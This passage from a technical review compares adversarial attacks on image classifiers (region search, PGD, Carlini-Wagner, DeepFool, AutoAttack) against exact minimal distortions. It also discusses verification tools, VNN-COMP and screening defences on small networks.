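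The program now looks for the best adversarial example in the polytope, or linear region, that contains this point. For an original image $x$ it solves

$$\min_{z\in[0,1]^n}\|z-x\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Az\le b.$$

The constraints $Az\le b$ keep every ReLU in its current state and require a rival label to score at least as high as the original. The program solves this problem for each rival label and keeps the closest solution.

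It then jumps to a random point near the best adversarial example found so far. If that example is at distance $\|\delta\|_2$ from the original image, the length of the jump is

$$r=\|\delta\|_2\,u^{\gamma},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 6 or 9. With $\gamma=6$, half of the jumps are shorter than 1/64 of the current distance, but about one in nine is longer than half of it. Most jumps go towards the original image. If the new point has an on/off pattern that the program has already tried, it skips the region. Otherwise it solves the region and keeps the result if it is closer. After 400 or 500 jumps it moves on to the next starting point.

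The program tries only between 1,200 and 7,500 regions per image in the main experiments, so its result is still just an upper bound.

The matrix $A$ has at least one row per ReLU and one column per input value. For the largest network tested, with 2,883,593 units and 3,072 inputs, it would have almost nine billion entries. Croce and colleagues avoid storing it because their solver only uses its products with vectors, which forward and backward passes through the network can compute. The solver also works on the dual problem, which gives a lower bound on the distance in the region. It stops once that bound exceeds the best distance found so far, because the region can't contain anything better.

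The solver takes 500 steps, so it finds only an approximate minimum in each region. The program checks that the network changes its label at the resulting point and, if not, tries moving a little farther out. The attack is still slow, taking 150 hours on 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 for Carlini-Wagner, 18 for PGD with 10,000 starts at a single budget, and less than a minute for DeepFool.

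### How far the other attacks were off

The largest errors were on an MNIST network adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations but attacked under $L_2$. The table shows the share of 500 test images that each attack left correctly classified. Without an attack, the network classifies 98.4% of them correctly.

| $L_2$ budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
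|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2.0, at most 3.2% of the images are robust, but PGD with 10,000 starts found no adversarial example for more than half of them. It missed at least 53% of the vulnerable images, while Carlini-Wagner missed at least 64% and DeepFool at least 93%.

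The same figures put a lower bound on the attacks' distance errors. Region search brings the accuracy below 50% somewhere between budgets of 1.0 and 1.5, so its median distance is under 1.5. The Carlini-Wagner median is above 2.5, at least 67% too high, and DeepFool's is above 3.0, at least twice the true median. Running Carlini-Wagner for ten times as many iterations lowered the accuracy at a budget of 2.0 only from 65.2% to 64.4%.

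Size can't be the main explanation, because this network has only two convolutional and two fully connected layers. On a second network with the same architecture but standard training, PGD with 10,000 starts and Carlini-Wagner stayed within three percentage points of region search at every budget. On a third, trained against $L_2$ perturbations, PGD with 10,000 starts beat region search by up to five points. The problem seems to come from combining $L_\infty$ training with an $L_2$ attack. One plausible reason is that when a network is trained to resist small changes to every pixel, its scores barely change near the image, so the gradient gives little information about where the decision boundary is.

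Anyone relying on the small-network Reluplex experiments would have expected Carlini-Wagner to do much better on the larger network than it did. Carlini and colleagues also tested an $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network with 72 ReLUs under a different norm, $L_1$, and the solver improved on the Carlini-Wagner distances by only 6.3% on average in the 64 solved instances. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ in size and the larger one was tested under $L_2$.

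The ranking of the attacks changed on other datasets. For an $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network with more than 375,000 units, Carlini-Wagner was the strongest attack at the largest budget, leaving 12.0% of images correctly classified. Region search left 13.0%, DeepFool 24.2% and PGD with 10,000 starts 32.4%. PGD's settings may partly explain its weaker result, since it took only 40 steps per start, each a quarter of the budget in length. On traffic signs, no attack beat region search at any budget, but the best of the other attacks was never more than 4.2 percentage points behind.

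Croce and colleagues attacked two versions of a residual network with 2.9 million units, about 40,000 times as many as in the Reluplex experiments. Region search and PGD with 1,000 starts differed by at most one image in a hundred at nine of the ten budgets. At the tenth, on the $L_\infty$-trained version, region search left 12 images correctly classified, PGD left 15, and DeepFool left 37. There is no Carlini-Wagner result because the attack's default settings failed to produce meaningful distances on these networks.

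### Why agreement between attacks is weak evidence

The close agreement between PGD and region search doesn't prove that either is near the minimum. Let $a$ be the distance from one attack, $b$ the shorter distance from a better attack and $d^*$ the exact minimal distance. Since $d^*\le b$,

$$\frac{a-d^*}{d^*}\ \ge\ \frac{a-b}{b}.$$

If two attacks find adversarial examples at distances 3.0 and 2.4, the first distance is at least 25% too high, because the exact minimum is at most 2.4. If the exact minimum is 2.0, the first distance is 50% too high and the second is 20% too high. If both attacks find 2.4, the comparison shows only that their error is at least 0%, which is true of every attack.

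Putting a maximum on an attack's error requires a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Relaxations can prove such distances on networks where a complete search is too slow, but these distances are usually too small to show how accurate the attack is. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, on networks with random weights, lower bounds from linear programming were between a third and a half of the PGD distances. If the bound is half the PGD distance, the attack could overestimate the minimal distortion by anything from 0% to 100%, and if it is a third, by up to 200%. Computing tighter bounds for the hidden units did not help significantly.

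Statistical estimates take less computation but can be wrong. Siedel and colleagues tested CLEVER, which samples gradients near an image to estimate how quickly the network's scores could change, then uses that rate to estimate a distance within which the label should not change. On a network trained with random noise and other image alterations, 54% of the $L_\infty$ estimates were larger than the distance to an adversarial example that an attack had found. On an adversarially trained network, about 14% of the $L_2$ estimates were too large by the same test. The $L_2$ estimates on this network averaged 0.40 and the attack distances averaged 1.78, so the gap would be too wide for the estimates to be of much use even if all of them were valid.

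Recent attacks agree closely under $L_\infty$, the norm that researchers test most. Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on 30 defended networks, using 1,000 images for each. At the standard $L_\infty$ budgets, the robust accuracies from AutoAttack and the largest ensemble differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any network. Two methods are less likely than one to miss a weakness, but both of these rely heavily on automatically tuned versions of PGD, so they could miss the same ones.

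Under $L_2$, the results again depend on the norm used in training. For the four CIFAR-10 networks trained against $L_2$ perturbations alone, AutoAttack and the largest ensemble differed by at most 0.1 points. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations, and the ensemble found $L_2$ robust accuracies 0.4 to 4.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. In the worst case, AutoAttack gave 20.3% and the ensemble 15.5%, so at least 24% of the images that withstood AutoAttack were not robust. These failures are much milder than those on MNIST, but they suggest that a mismatch between the training and attack norms also matters on large networks.

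The ensembles' scores for closeness to the best known distances, mostly above 99%, look more reassuring than they should. Let $m$ be the largest of the best known distances, $\bar b$ their mean and $\bar a$ the mean distance for the attack under test, with any distance above $m$ counted as $m$. Over the correctly classified images, the score works out to

$$\frac{m-\bar a}{m-\bar b}.$$

If $m=10$ and $\bar b=2$, an attack with a mean distance of 2.08 scores 99%, although its distances are 4% higher than the best ones that the attacks in the collection found. If all of the attacks miss the same closer examples, the score doesn't change.

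### What complete verifiers can handle now

Complete verifiers have improved greatly since the first exact-distance experiments, when Carlini and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred units. Troxell and colleagues state that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. But parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues could verify a network with over 100,000 ReLUs because most of the ReLUs were stable.

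VNN-COMP shows more concretely which networks verifiers are now tested on. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams entered in 2026 and that the problems included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, small vision transformers and VGG-16, a well-known network for full-size photographs. Including a network in the competition doesn't mean that verifiers can settle every image, as the undecided CIFAR-100 problems show.

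These are all fixed-budget queries, so no team has to find a minimal distance. The time limits in a set may total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100. Mixed-integer formulations can minimize distance directly, but the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses one only for smaller networks.

A binary search with ten queries of 3.6 minutes each would take 36 minutes per image, or 1,200 hours for 2,000 images, which is feasible for a research group. The main obstacle is that many of the last queries, close to the minimum, would time out. If the verifier proves an image safe at 1/255 and the best attack succeeds at 3/255, the attack's distortion could be anywhere from exact to 200% too high.

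Rounding can also affect the answer very close to the boundary. Since 2026, VNN-COMP has let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any numerical tolerance. The organizers run each counterexample in one fixed software environment, because a different one might give a different label. They acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which label is correct in exact arithmetic.

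### The small network as a screen

Carlini and colleagues propose using a small network to screen defences, but don't claim that their measurements hold for large networks. Researchers can apply a defence such as adversarial training to a network of any size, including one small enough for computing exact distances. The paper argues that a defence that is ineffective on a large dataset is probably ineffective on a small one too, and that the exact distances will show this. Passing the test should therefore increase confidence in the defence at larger scale.

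Passing a test on small networks should raise confidence in a defence more when few bad defences pass. Suppose half of all proposed defences are bad and every good one passes. If the test catches 80% of the bad ones, about 17% of those that pass are bad. If it catches only 20%, the share is 44%, slightly below the 50% before the test.

Nobody has measured how often computing exact distances on small networks would expose a weak defence. Carlini and colleagues tested only adversarial training, which had already withstood strong attacks, and it passed. Researchers could estimate the rate using seven defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and turned out to be vulnerable. They could train small versions of all seven, compute exact distances, and count how many the test would have caught.

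Failing the screen isn't conclusive either. Adversarial training needs a network with enough capacity to fit the attacked images as well as the clean ones. A defence with the same requirement could fail on a network with 72 ReLUs but work on one with a million.

Passing the screen proves nothing about how an attack performs at scale, because exact distances on one network imply nothing about another, even one of the same size. In two cases, good results on small networks were also a poor guide to later performance, although neither comparison is clean because the norms and settings differ. Carlini-Wagner came within about 12% of the minimum on the Reluplex networks, then overestimated the median by at least 67% on a larger MNIST network. DeepFool was the best single attack on Marro and Lombardi's small CIFAR-10 networks, but in the main experiments of Croce and colleagues it was, on average,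 the furthest from the best result on all three datasets.

The screen is more useful for catching faulty attacks. When the exact distance is known, a large error, such as the sixfold overestimate from the Brendel-Bethge settings on CIFAR-10, can't be mistaken for robustness. Because UG100 includes both the networks and the exact distances, anyone can check an attack this way without running a solver. The fault may lie in the settings rather than the algorithm, but it needs to be fixed in either case before anyone trusts the attack's distances on a network too large to check.
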